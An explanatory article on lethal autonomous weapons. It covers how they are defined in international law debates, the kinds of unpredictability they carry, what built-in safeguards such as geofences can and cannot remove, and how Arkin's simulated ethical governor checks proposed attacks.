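# Unpredictability in lethal autonomous weapons: what built-in safeguards can and cannot remove

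## Lethal autonomous weapons and the safeguards built into them

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person still switches it on and usually decides where it will operate, for how long and against what kind of target, but does not pick the particular tank, radar or truck that it hits. Warships have long carried automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and a landmine also meets the definition because it explodes when someone or something sets off its fuze. Newer designs travel over wide areas and recognise targets with software trained on data, so their users find it harder to foresee what they will hit. In response, engineers have proposed *built-in safeguards*, which are limits inside the weapon itself meant to stop an unwanted attack even when nobody is watching.

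### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments and humanitarian organisations word their definitions of autonomous weapons differently but agree on the core. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) is by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold *international humanitarian law*, the law of armed conflict. It defines them as weapons that, after someone has activated them, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The Pentagon's definition, which appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), is close to this. It expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further input.

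The 128 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons, agreed on the basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in September 2026, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had worked for more than two years from a running draft. The version in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator in those tasks. Under that draft, a weapon still meets the definition if a human sets the parameters of the target. Despite the word "lethal", it also meets the definition if its users only damage objects with it.

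Just before the group finished, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how to read the new wording, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. He said that a system should be judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished two ways of sending out a weapon. Personnel may identify a particular enemy formation and direct the weapon at it, or they may give the weapon a class of targets, such as tanks, and let it determine which objects in that class to attack. A weapon that selects targets from a class in this way falls under the definition.

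A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses each target. The ICRC also excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or "lock on" to a target that someone has already chosen, and computer tools that help staff plan attacks.

According to the ICRC, armed forces today typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can step in. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explain that older air-defence guns caused little alarm because they stay in one place, their users sit beside them, and they fire at simple targets, projectiles in the sky. If any of these conditions changes, the user knows less about what will happen, and a loitering munition can change all three.

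### One engagement, step by step

A *loitering munition* is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. It is not an autonomous weapon if an operator watches the video and approves the strike, because a person has then selected the target. But some models can attack without an operator. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a report of weapons whose makers had programmed them to attack without a data link to the operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

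Imagine a munition of that sort, built to destroy tanks, which a crew launches over a valley.

*Activation* is the last step that needs a person. The commander decides the type of target, the boundaries of the search area and the time in the air, and the crew enters these settings and launches the weapon. How much the crew has to enter depends on the model. Kayser and Pletsch note that some existing weapons require the user to set specific limits for each mission, while others come with several pre-programmed modes.

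*Sensing* begins once the munition is over the valley. Its sensors measure physical quantities, such as heat, light, movement, shape, speed, sound or radio emissions. At this point the weapon's computer holds only a stream of numbers and has not yet identified anything as a tank.

In the *matching* step, software compares these numbers with a *target profile*, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. A profile for a tank might combine the outline of the hull, the heat of the engine and a range of plausible speeds. The software will match anything that produces those readings, even if it is not a tank, and will miss any tank that does not produce them. The person who activates such a weapon therefore does not know specifically who or what it will strike, as the ICRC adviser Davison says in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

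The next step is the *decision*. Suppose the software scores each match between 0 and 1, and the designers have set a threshold of 0.9. If a vehicle inside the search area scores 0.93 and the munition has flying time left, the program proceeds to attack. With a higher threshold, the munition would pass over more real tanks, and with a lower one it would strike more things that are not tanks. This process does not resemble a commander's deliberation, and the ICRC objects to talk of machines "deciding" for that reason. In its view, the decision to carry out the attack always belongs to the human who launches the weapon.

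*Release* is the moment when force becomes hard to take back. On a missile battery, this is when the missile leaves the launcher. On a loitering munition, the release command starts the dive and arms the warhead, but the scene on the ground can still change in the seconds before impact.

A few minutes or much of an hour may pass between activation and release. The commander knows the target profile, the area and the period, but not which vehicle will trigger the strike, when it will happen, or who will be standing nearby. The ICRC's published position on these weapons treats this gap in the user's knowledge as the central feature of the technology, and the gap exists even when every component works perfectly.

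### Hand-written software and trained components

The matching step can work in two ways. One is hand-written software, in which a programmer states the rule. For example, an air-defence gun might fire at any object that approaches the ship faster than a given speed, is on course to hit it, and does not identify itself as friendly. Existing air-defence systems with autonomous modes generally rely on simple control software of this type. An engineer can read the rule and work out what the program will do for any input, although the input may be wrong.

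To build a trained component, developers instead collect many examples, such as images labelled "tank" or "not a tank", and a *machine learning* procedure adjusts the component's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels. No programmer writes down what a tank looks like. The trained component can pick out a half-hidden vehicle that no hand-written rule would catch. But an engineer cannot tell just by inspecting the numbers how the component will respond to a picture unlike the examples.

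The mix of hand-written and trained software varies between weapons. Programmers commonly write by hand the code that keeps the drone stable in the air, follows a route, counts down a timer, compares the position with a boundary and arms the warhead. They usually train a model to recognise objects in camera or infrared images. In the munition over the valley, a trained component would then produce the score of 0.93, which is an estimate, and a hand-written line of code would compare it exactly with 0.9.

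"Artificial intelligence" is a poor name for this dividing line because a weapon can be autonomous without any AI, as the ICRC points out, and because the term has no precise boundary. Kayser and Pletsch repeat an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a digital thermostat has two rules, one for too hot and one for too cold, and nobody can say whether it would become AI at 17 rules or at 20.

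Developers can finish training a component before the weapon leaves the factory, so that the component no longer changes. If it keeps learning during the mission, the weapon may behave differently when it strikes than it did when the commander activated it. The ICRC argues that such systems would probably be unlawful by nature, because force could then fall in circumstances the user had not foreseen. The GGE on LAWS included a related measure in its December 2025 draft, under which states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.

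### What the law asks of an attack

Three rules of international humanitarian law come up throughout the debate. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight. *Proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

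Only people and states can hold these duties. This raises a problem of timing for autonomous weapons, because lawyers disagree about when an "attack" with one begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, since that is the last point at which a human can make the legal judgement. On this view, the commander in the example would have to be satisfied before launch that every strike the munition might carry out in the valley during its flight would be lawful, allowing for changes he could reasonably foresee.

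Some lawful targets are harder for an autonomous weapon to identify than others. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian truck that an army has borrowed to move soldiers is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to strike such trucks could as easily hit similar ones carrying fleeing civilians.

### What a built-in safeguard is

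A built-in safeguard is a limit in the weapon's hardware or software meant to prevent unwanted attacks. The munition over the valley could have a *geofence*, a boundary stored in its software that blocks the dive whenever the position reading lies outside the valley. It could also have a timer that disarms the warhead after forty minutes. In its draft, the GGE on LAWS listed self-destruct, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation mechanisms among the measures that states should consider. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed a far more ambitious safeguard, an *ethical governor*, which would check each proposed lethal action against coded rules and block those that break them.

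Some governments already require safeguards in weapons. In its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, the US Department of Defense required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles would not select and engage new targets by themselves if they lost communications. Semi-autonomous weapons should engage only targets chosen by an operator. This requirement is a safeguard in the strict sense because it has to work when no one can reach the weapon.

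A commander can impose the same limit without any engineering by ordering the crew never to launch where the munition might drift out of the valley. An operator can also watch the munition's position on a screen and recall it when it strays. These two methods and the geofence fail for different reasons. An order fails if the crew ignores it or misjudges the wind. Recall can fail if the operator is tired or looking after five other drones, or if an enemy has jammed the link. The geofence needs neither obedience nor a link, but it depends on the position reading, so an enemy can defeat it by feeding the receiver a false position, without anyone on the launching side noticing.

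Military writers usually describe supervision in terms of a loop. A human *in* the loop chooses or approves the target, while a human *on* the loop can stop a weapon that would otherwise proceed. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches human-in-the-loop systems to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and human-on-the-loop systems to its operator-supervised ones. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief.

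In practice these kinds of control overlap. An abort switch is hardware, but it works only when an operator presses it, so it belongs with supervision. A limit on flying time may be set in an order or in software. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* describes a 2020 report in which the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute concluded that human control over the use of force needs a combination of controls, including limits on how the weapon may operate. It also notes that people can supervise a system only if it runs at a speed they can follow. Engineers are drawn to built-in safeguards partly because such safeguards do not have to wait for a human to react.

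### The question, and three answers

Safeguards prevent some bad attacks. If its timer works, a munition that disarms itself after forty minutes will not kill a farmer who finds it the next morning. It is less clear that safeguards could prevent every attack that nobody foresaw, since designers have to think of a danger before they can build a barrier against it. Unpredictability covers several kinds of uncertainty, and some of it may remain even when every safeguard is in place and working as designed. This remainder is the weapon's *residual unpredictability*. If it cannot be eliminated, someone has to judge whether a weapon with a small remainder is acceptable, and who or what the weapon should be compared with.

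Some argue that good design can make these weapons lawful enough, and perhaps better at sparing civilians than the weapons they replace. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) identifies this argument from results as the main ethical case for them, though the ICRC does not adopt it. Russia took a similar position in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, its delegate spoke of "big advantages" under humanitarian law and saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

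Others hold that design cannot make some autonomous weapons acceptable, and that the law should ban those weapons. The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, prohibits all those that target humans directly, and restricts the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, also calls for a treaty that would prohibit some systems and control others.

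Another approach is to accept that a limit exists and manage the remaining risk, as engineers do with aircraft. The Pentagon's 2012 directive came close to this view. Its stated aim, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, was "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive did not aim to eliminate these failures, and it listed human error, software faults and enemy cyber attacks among their possible causes.

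States have not chosen between these answers. Anews reported that they gave the group of experts another two years at the CCW's review conference in November 2026.

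## What "unpredictable" means for a weapon

A crew that calls its munition unpredictable may mean that it often breaks down, or that it works perfectly but strikes at a moment nobody expected. Holland Michel (2020) examined such meanings in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) quotes Holland Michel's definition of predictability as the "extent to which a system's outputs or effects can be anticipated". For a weapon, the person who activates it has to anticipate those effects before activation. A strike does not become more predictable for the crew if engineers explain it from the flight log a week later.

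### Three kinds of unpredictability

*Technical unpredictability* is uncertainty about how well the system will perform its functions, including how it will fail. Bode and Watts, drawing on Holland Michel, explain that the issue is whether the system will carry out a task as accurately and reliably as it did in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. Suppose the munition over the valley recognised 95 out of 100 tanks on a test range in summer. The crew cannot be sure it will do as well over snow. They also cannot tell whether it will err by missing tanks, which wastes a munition, or by scoring a tractor above the threshold, which could kill a farmer.

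The same uncertainty affects an unarmed drone that soldiers send into a cave to map the passages and look for people. Dust may spoil its laser rangefinder's readings, and the soldiers may not know whether the drone will then stop, turn back or fly into a wall.

*Operational unpredictability* is uncertainty about which individual actions the system will take on a mission, even when it works as designed. Suppose the cave drone's only navigation rule is to take the wider passage at every fork. The soldiers know the rule, but not whether the drone will turn left or right at the second fork, because they have never seen that fork. They need the drone because they have no map of the cave. The munition's crew are in a similar position with the vehicles in the valley.

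According to Holland Michel, operational unpredictability is particularly inherent in systems built for a wide range of inputs and complex, changing surroundings. He adds that a learning-based system may reach its goal in a way no person would think reasonable. Engineers could not remove operational unpredictability completely without removing the reason for using the machine.

*Unpredictability of effects* is uncertainty about who or what an attack will hit, where and when. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) illustrates it with a landmine. The mine may explode every time something heavy enough presses on it, and everyone may understand how it works, but the soldier who buries it does not know who will step on it or when. Similarly, the ICRC says, a loitering munition that attacks radars may reliably home in on the right type of signal, but its user does not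 know which radar it will hit or whether civilians are nearby. Bode and Watts note that homing missiles leave less of this uncertainty because they can search only a small area for a short time.

A system can be high in one kind of unpredictability and low in another. The landmine has almost no operational unpredictability, because it can only explode, but its effects are very hard to foresee. The cave drone may take hundreds of turns that nobody could list in advance, but the worst direct effect is probably a collision. A loitering munition with a trained recognition component can be high in all three kinds.

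### Reliability

Reliability is how often a system performs as intended under stated conditions. For most weapons, this was the main thing a buyer needed to know. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the states parties to the CCW, the ethicist Wallach (2016) argued that predictability needed defining only because traditional engineering standards of reliability no longer suffice for increasingly autonomous machines.

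Two weapons can be equally reliable even if a crew can foresee how only one of them will fail. Suppose two models of munition each perform as intended in 990 out of 1,000 trials. All ten failures of the first model are duds, in which the munition dives at a tank but the warhead does not explode. The crew can plan for that by launching a second munition and warning their own troops about unexploded warheads. The second model's ten failures have nothing in common. One munition dives at a greenhouse, another at a bus with a ladder on its roof, and nobody can predict what the eleventh will hit.

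A high average can also hide a few very bad outcomes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common in AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), whose failures are mostly harmless but sometimes catastrophic. Conversely, the ICRC points out that a system may fail frequently and still be predictable in its general functioning and likely effects.

Some engineers use "predictability" more narrowly than Holland Michel does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines it as a system's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail, and treats it as one of four components of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and safety. This ability would be useful in a weapon because the software could hold back from doubtful attacks, but even if a munition measured its own chance of error perfectly, its crew would still not know which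 tank it was going to hit.

### Opacity

A system is opaque, or a "black box", when people can see what it does but cannot find out why. Many trained components are opaque, and some writers treat opacity and unpredictability as nearly the same. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) even claims that nobody can control or measure what they do not understand.

Engineers can measure an opaque component's error rate and use it to forecast errors without knowing how the component works. Suppose a component labels pictures of vehicles and, over many trials, gets 2 percent of them wrong. If the conditions stay the same and the errors are independent, the engineers should expect about 20 errors in the next 1,000 pictures, with roughly a 95 percent chance of between 11 and 29. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is otherwise pessimistic about the subject, accepts that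 unpredictability differs from unexplainability and does not rule out useful statistics.

The forecast has two limits. It gives the number of errors but not which pictures the component will get wrong, and a commander about to launch one munition cares about one picture. It also holds only while conditions stay the same. If the army moves from desert to forest, the error rate may rise from 2 percent to 20, and an engineer who understood the component might have predicted this. The campaign group Article 36 makes the more careful claim that people lose predictability if they do not understand a system well enough. For example, an engineer who knows that the component relies on a tank's shadow will not trust it on a cloudy day.

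Understanding a system does not make it predictable either. The cave drone's rule about wider passages is easy to understand, but the soldiers still cannot use it to predict where the drone will go.

### Randomness

A program is deterministic if the same input and the same starting state always produce the same output. Such a program can still be hard to predict. A well-known arithmetic procedure starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, or multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 26, it reaches 1 after 10 steps, and from 28 it takes 18. From 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232 on the way. The procedure involves no chance, but mathematicians have not proved that it always reaches 1, and they know no general shortcut that gives the number of steps for every starting number. One normally has to run the procedure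 to find out what it does from a new number.

This is a small example of a general problem. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, notes that since the 1950s mathematicians have been proving limits on how well anyone can predict artificial systems.

A munition is unpredictable for a simpler reason. The crew cannot compute its output before launch because the images it will process do not exist yet. This is true even if the software is entirely deterministic and engineers who later replay the recorded images get the score of 0.93 every time. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) explains that "frozen" systems, which no longer learn once they are in use, are also unpredictable. Their training data may represent the problem badly, or the training may have fitted them too closely to its examples. Some frozen systems also carry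 an internal state from one moment to the next, so the same picture can produce different results depending on what came before it.

Random events can be quite predictable in large numbers. A gunner cannot say where the next artillery shell will land, but he knows from firing tables how widely a hundred shells will scatter. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) suggests that the overall behaviour of an intelligent system is often predictable in the same way, just as people can predict the outcome of a common physical process without tracking particular atoms.

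Randomness can still be harmful. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, the engineer Cummings (2026) warns that generative AI can introduce uncontrolled non-determinism, and considers the technology highly unsuitable for weapons partly for that reason. Designers can remove the randomness from many systems, which makes faults easier to reproduce and repair, but the crew would still not know what the sensors would pick up.

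### A matter of degree

Wallach told the delegates that only a law of physics is absolutely predictable, and that everything else is predictable to some degree, which could in theory be expressed as a probability. The degree depends on the question. The crew might be 99 percent sure that the munition will stay inside the search area, 80 percent sure that it will find a tank there, and 5 percent sure that it will hit the tank nearest the bridge. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) allows for this by defining predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate particular indicators, such as performance or safety, at whatever level of detail interests them.

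The degree of unpredictability also depends on how people use the weapon. Bode and Watts list three influences from Holland Michel's study: the complexity of the task, the complexity of the surroundings and the number of systems that interact. The ICRC adds that tighter limits on the task, the area and the duration make the consequences easier to foresee. If the crew shorten the search from forty minutes to five and confine it to a stretch of road they have watched all morning, they may know almost exactly which vehicle the same munition will strike.

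Blanchard and colleagues therefore describe predictability as a spectrum and expect real systems to fall between its two ends. A fully predictable system would be a rigid mechanism that could hardly adapt to anything, and no armed force would want a completely unpredictable one. This makes it difficult to write a legal ban on "unpredictable" weapons, like the one the ICRC has proposed, because someone has to decide where on the spectrum the ban begins.

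No machine's unpredictability is boundless, because its hardware and software limit what it can do. An unarmed drone sent into a cave cannot shoot anyone there. A munition with one warhead can make only one strike. If it flies at 100 kilometres an hour and carries fuel for forty minutes, it cannot hit anything more than about 67 kilometres from the launcher, whatever goes wrong with its software.

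Such bounds rule out some feared outcomes, like a small munition destroying a city, but they may still be very wide. The crew had one valley in mind, but a circle with a radius of 67 kilometres covers about 14,000 square kilometres.

### What remains after the safeguards

*Residual unpredictability* is the unpredictability that remains when every built-in safeguard is in place and working as designed. It excludes ordinary breakdowns, such as a geofence failing because its chip has burnt out. It includes an attack that a geofence allows because an enemy has fed it a false position, since the geofence is still working as designed.

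Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, use the term *predictability problem* for the difficulty of foreseeing what an AI system will do once it is deployed. They include correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones, and argue that even a system developed without mistakes may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted, and that nobody could have foreseen at deployment. Suppose a munition correctly identifies a tank, but its crew have just climbed out with their hands up. The software has matched the target profile, yet the commander would have wanted to stop the attack.

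The argument that safeguards cannot remove all of this unpredictability has four premises:

1. Built-in safeguards act on the machine's own picture of the situation.
2. That picture can be wrong in ways nobody listed beforehand.
3. Rules, proofs and tests cover only what their authors modelled or sampled.
4. War produces situations outside that coverage.

So some unpredictable behaviour remains.

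The "picture" in premise 1 is whatever the machine's computer has stored about the world, such as a position, a speed or the label "tank". The geofence uses the stored position, and Arkin's ethical governor would apply its rules to labels like "tank". Purely physical limits, such as fuel capacity, apply regardless of what the computer has stored.

Premise 2 is about mistakes that no one has foreseen. Engineers can often add a check for a mistake they know about. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* contrasts two errors. If tests had shown that a targeting camera might confuse trees with civilians, soldiers would know to watch for that. But if an infrared sensor picked up several radiators close together and the software labelled them as people, which had never happened in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until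 the shooting was over.

When UNIDIR released a later report by Holland Michel on data problems in autonomous systems, he said that the systems' failure modes were "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". He also called them "known unknowns", because engineers can be confident that such failures exist but can't list them. "Unforeseeable" is too strong for many of them, since a careful team would think of snow or smoke, but the premise requires only that the team's list is incomplete. Cummings expects AI-enabled weapons to share the latent failure modes of self-driving cars.

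A rough calculation supports premise 3. A small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Engineers could test a billion images and still have tried almost none of them. This figure exaggerates the difficulty, because most of those forms are meaningless noise that no camera would record. A good sample can also reveal a lot about images outside it, but it still leaves most possible images untested. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) likewise concludes that developers cannot exhaustively test the software of such systems. Wallach adds that every corrected error and every new feature can change the system's behaviour, which means more testing.

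For premise 4, Bode and Watts draw on the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote about friction and chance in war. An enemy chooses when, where and how to fight, and no commander can be sure of these choices beforehand. This puts a weapon in a worse position than most civilian machines. An enemy who learns what a munition was trained on has every reason to present it with something else, while a drone in a cave has no opponent trying to confuse it.

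A weapon can behave well in an untested situation and still be unpredictable there, because unpredictability concerns what people can know in advance. A munition that has only encountered green tanks may recognise a white one without difficulty. But if no test, proof or rule covers the white tank, the crew have less reason to be confident that the munition will recognise it, even if it does. A safeguard that blocked every attack would avoid this problem, but the munition would no longer be a usable weapon.

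The conclusion does not establish how much unpredictability remains, because the four premises would be true whether a weapon surprised its users on one flight in fifty or one in a million. The amount depends on the weapon's design, its surroundings and how much work goes into testing it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, says that unpredictability may be inherent in these models but that thorough evaluation can reduce it.

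Whether the remaining unpredictability is acceptable is a separate question. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a highly unpredictable system may be acceptable under certain conditions, if its actual impact is negligible. The cave drone probably qualifies. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that unpredictability should affect how, when and where armies use these weapons, but that it supports no blanket conclusion about them. Wallach, by contrast, called for a broad prohibition, with perhaps a few exceptions. The fact that some unpredictability remains was not enough to support this, so he also relied on legal and ethical objections, and on the point that the risk grows with the power of the munitions, up to submarines that could launch nuclear warheads.

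## How the ethical governor decides whether a weapon may fire

A geofence limits where a weapon may attack, and a timer limits when. The ethical governor would check whether the attack itself is lawful. In 2009, Arkin and his Georgia Institute of Technology colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan presented a prototype that ran only in a simulator. According to Dennis and Fisher's *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first software that reasons explicitly about ethics.

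Arkin proposed the work in 2006, and the US Army funded it with $300,000 over three years, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. He spent the first year surveying military people, roboticists and policy makers, the second designing the system and the third building and testing it. In the conclusion of his 117-page report on the design, he called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) reproduces that conclusion.

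### A gate between the controller and the weapon

Arkin's design starts from a robot aircraft that can already propose attacks. Its *controller* is the software that chooses what the aircraft does next, and its *actuators* are the parts that carry out commands, such as the bomb release. The governor sits between the two, so every lethal command must pass through it. The designers described it as an add-on to the existing system and a deliberate bottleneck that forces a second check before the robot uses lethal force. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which mechanically kept the engine within safe limits.

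The formal aim is short. In each situation the controller proposes a response, written ρ, which may or may not be lethal. A lethal response counts as "ethical" if it complies with the law of war and with the *rules of engagement*, the orders that tell forces when they may fire. The governor then works like a function G, which takes the proposed response and returns the one that the actuators receive:

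- G(ρ) = ρ, if ρ is non-lethal or is an ethical lethal response
- G(ρ) = ∅, if ρ is an unethical lethal response

The symbol ∅ is the null response, meaning the weapon does not fire. If the function works, no unethical lethal response reaches the actuators. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a 2012 restatement of the design by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, also allowed the governor to replace the blocked attack with an acceptable alternative.

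To meet the goal this definition sets, the computer has to work out from sensor data and coded rules whether each proposed attack is unethical.

### From sensor data to evidence

One of the governor's two halves, *evidential reasoning*, turns sensor data, information about the target, the proposed attack and the mission settings into short assertions that a logic program can use. An assertion might be that the target is inside a *kill zone* (an area where the mission orders allow attacks) or that it is close to a medical facility. Evidential reasoning stores the assertions on an *evidence blackboard*, a shared area of memory, and recomputes them each time the controller proposes an action.

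Every attack requires the assertion TargetDiscriminated, which means that the system has identified a legitimate target with enough certainty. The sensing software gives each object a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a certainty score. The governor compares this score with a threshold that people choose before the mission. For the munition over the valley, with a threshold of 0.9, a score of either 0.93 or 0.99 would produce the assertion, so the rules treat a marginal identification the same as a near-certain one. The robot may not attack if the score is below the threshold, though the designers suggested that it could move to get a better look.

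### The stored rules

Arkin's group called the governor's rules *constraints*. Some are prohibitions, which describe attacks the robot must not make, and others are obligations, which describe attacks its orders require.

The computer stores each constraint as a record. The record contains the constraint's type, its origin, a plain-English description, a switch that shows whether it is active, and a *logical form* that the computer can evaluate. For example, the prohibition that protects cultural property has this logical form:

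TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The prohibition applies when both parts are true. The governor shows people the English description but uses only the formula to decide this. The description forbids attacks on cultural property, but the formula covers any target near it, so somebody has to choose what distance counts as near.

The design keeps prohibitions from the law of war in a long-term store across missions and requires special permission from two people to change them. It keeps each mission's rules of engagement in a short-term store.

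### The test for firing

The governor's other half, *constraint application*, compares the rules with the evidence. A component called the constraint marshaller fetches the active rules, and the *constraint interpreter*, a logic program, evaluates them. In the 2012 version the whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Continue only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has assumed responsibility.
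2. Check that the evidence includes TargetDiscriminated. If it does not, hold fire.
3. Evaluate every active prohibition. If even one applies, hold fire.
4. Evaluate the active obligations. If none applies, hold fire.
5. Look for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with acceptable damage to civilians. If there is none, hold fire.
6. Attack.

Leaving aside the conditions in step 1, the test is a single logical formula:

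Fire only if D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ A

D stands for a discriminated target, each F for a prohibition, each O for an obligation, and A for an acceptable release point. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The formula requires that no prohibition applies and that at least one obligation does.

If the interpreter finds a violation, it sends a message to the *lethality permitter*, the gate through which commands reach the actuators. The permitter removes the lethal part of the command, and in the prototype the aircraft then resumes its mission. The interpreter also reports which rule blocked the attack, so that planning software or a human commander can try something else. A separate branch of the procedure reclassifies people who have surrendered or are wounded as non-combatants and instructs friendly forces to take them prisoner.

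The governor is stricter than a list of forbidden attacks because it also requires an obligation to attack. The target must be lawful, and the mission orders must require its destruction. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argued in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that this helps to assign responsibility, because a person has read and accepted the order behind every attack.

Missing evidence can either prevent an attack or allow one. If the software fails to recognise a convoy, no obligation to fire applies and the aircraft holds fire. If it fails to detect a hospital and the interpreter treats unstated facts as false, the prohibition on attacking hospitals isn't triggered, so it doesn't stop the attack.

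### Choosing a weapon and a release point

The *collateral damage estimator* carries out step 5. It estimates how many people an attack would kill and how many buildings it would damage, using stored figures for each weapon. Arkin's group made up these figures for the demonstration. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles they were:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the target | Radius for combatants | Radius for civilians | Radius for buildings |
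|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 (500-pound bomb) | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

Each radius is the distance from the point of impact within which the program predicts casualties or damage. The civilian radius is twice the combatant radius, which makes the estimate somewhat cautious. On these figures, the bomb is 4.5 times as likely as the missile to destroy the convoy, but it endangers civilians over about 1.2 square kilometres, an area 10,000 times as large as the missile's.

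A second table sets how much civilian damage is acceptable. Each target has a level of *military necessity*, from 1 for the least important to 5 for the most important:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the governor accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

These values are also hypothetical, and lawyers dispute whether anyone can reduce proportionality to a table like this. At level 5 the table permits even high collateral damage, but the prohibitions still apply, so the governor would reject a release point that damages a hospital.

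The search begins with the most effective weapon. For every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target, the program checks the prohibitions again and estimates the casualties and damage. It keeps the least harmful point. If the damage there is acceptable for the target's level of necessity, the search ends. Otherwise, the program repeats these steps with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

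### Two simulated missions

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan described two missions in detail. In both, an unmanned aircraft flies a fixed route with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. It may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. The targets have a military necessity of 2, so only low collateral damage is acceptable. The researchers set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack.

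In one mission the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The case is based on a real event from 2006, when US forces declined to bomb Taliban at a funeral. The evidence on the blackboard includes assertions that the target is discriminated, is in a kill zone, is a gathering of soldiers, and is near a cultural landmark. Because the soldiers are inside the kill zone, an attack would not violate the prohibition on attacks outside the mission area. But the prohibition that protects cultural property applies, so the permitter suppresses the attack before the program chooses a weapon.

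This result depends on the researchers' decision, made before the simulated flight, to treat a cemetery as a cultural landmark. The rule's description mentions buildings dedicated to religion, art and science, and historic monuments, but not cemeteries. If the researchers had not treated the cemetery as a landmark, the assertion would have been missing and this prohibition would not have blocked the attack.

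In the other mission, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the convoy as a target, and an obligation applies: "Enemy convoys must be engaged." So the program starts searching for a release point for the GBU-12.

The program rejects one candidate point of impact because the bomb would damage the hospital, which the law of war protects. It also rejects any that would damage the apartment building, because the casualties would be too high for a target of this importance. According to the stored figures, a GBU-12 can destroy the convoy from up to 1,000 feet away but damages buildings only within 500 feet. The program therefore finds a point that spares both buildings, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi. The damage counts as low, so the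 governor permits the attack.

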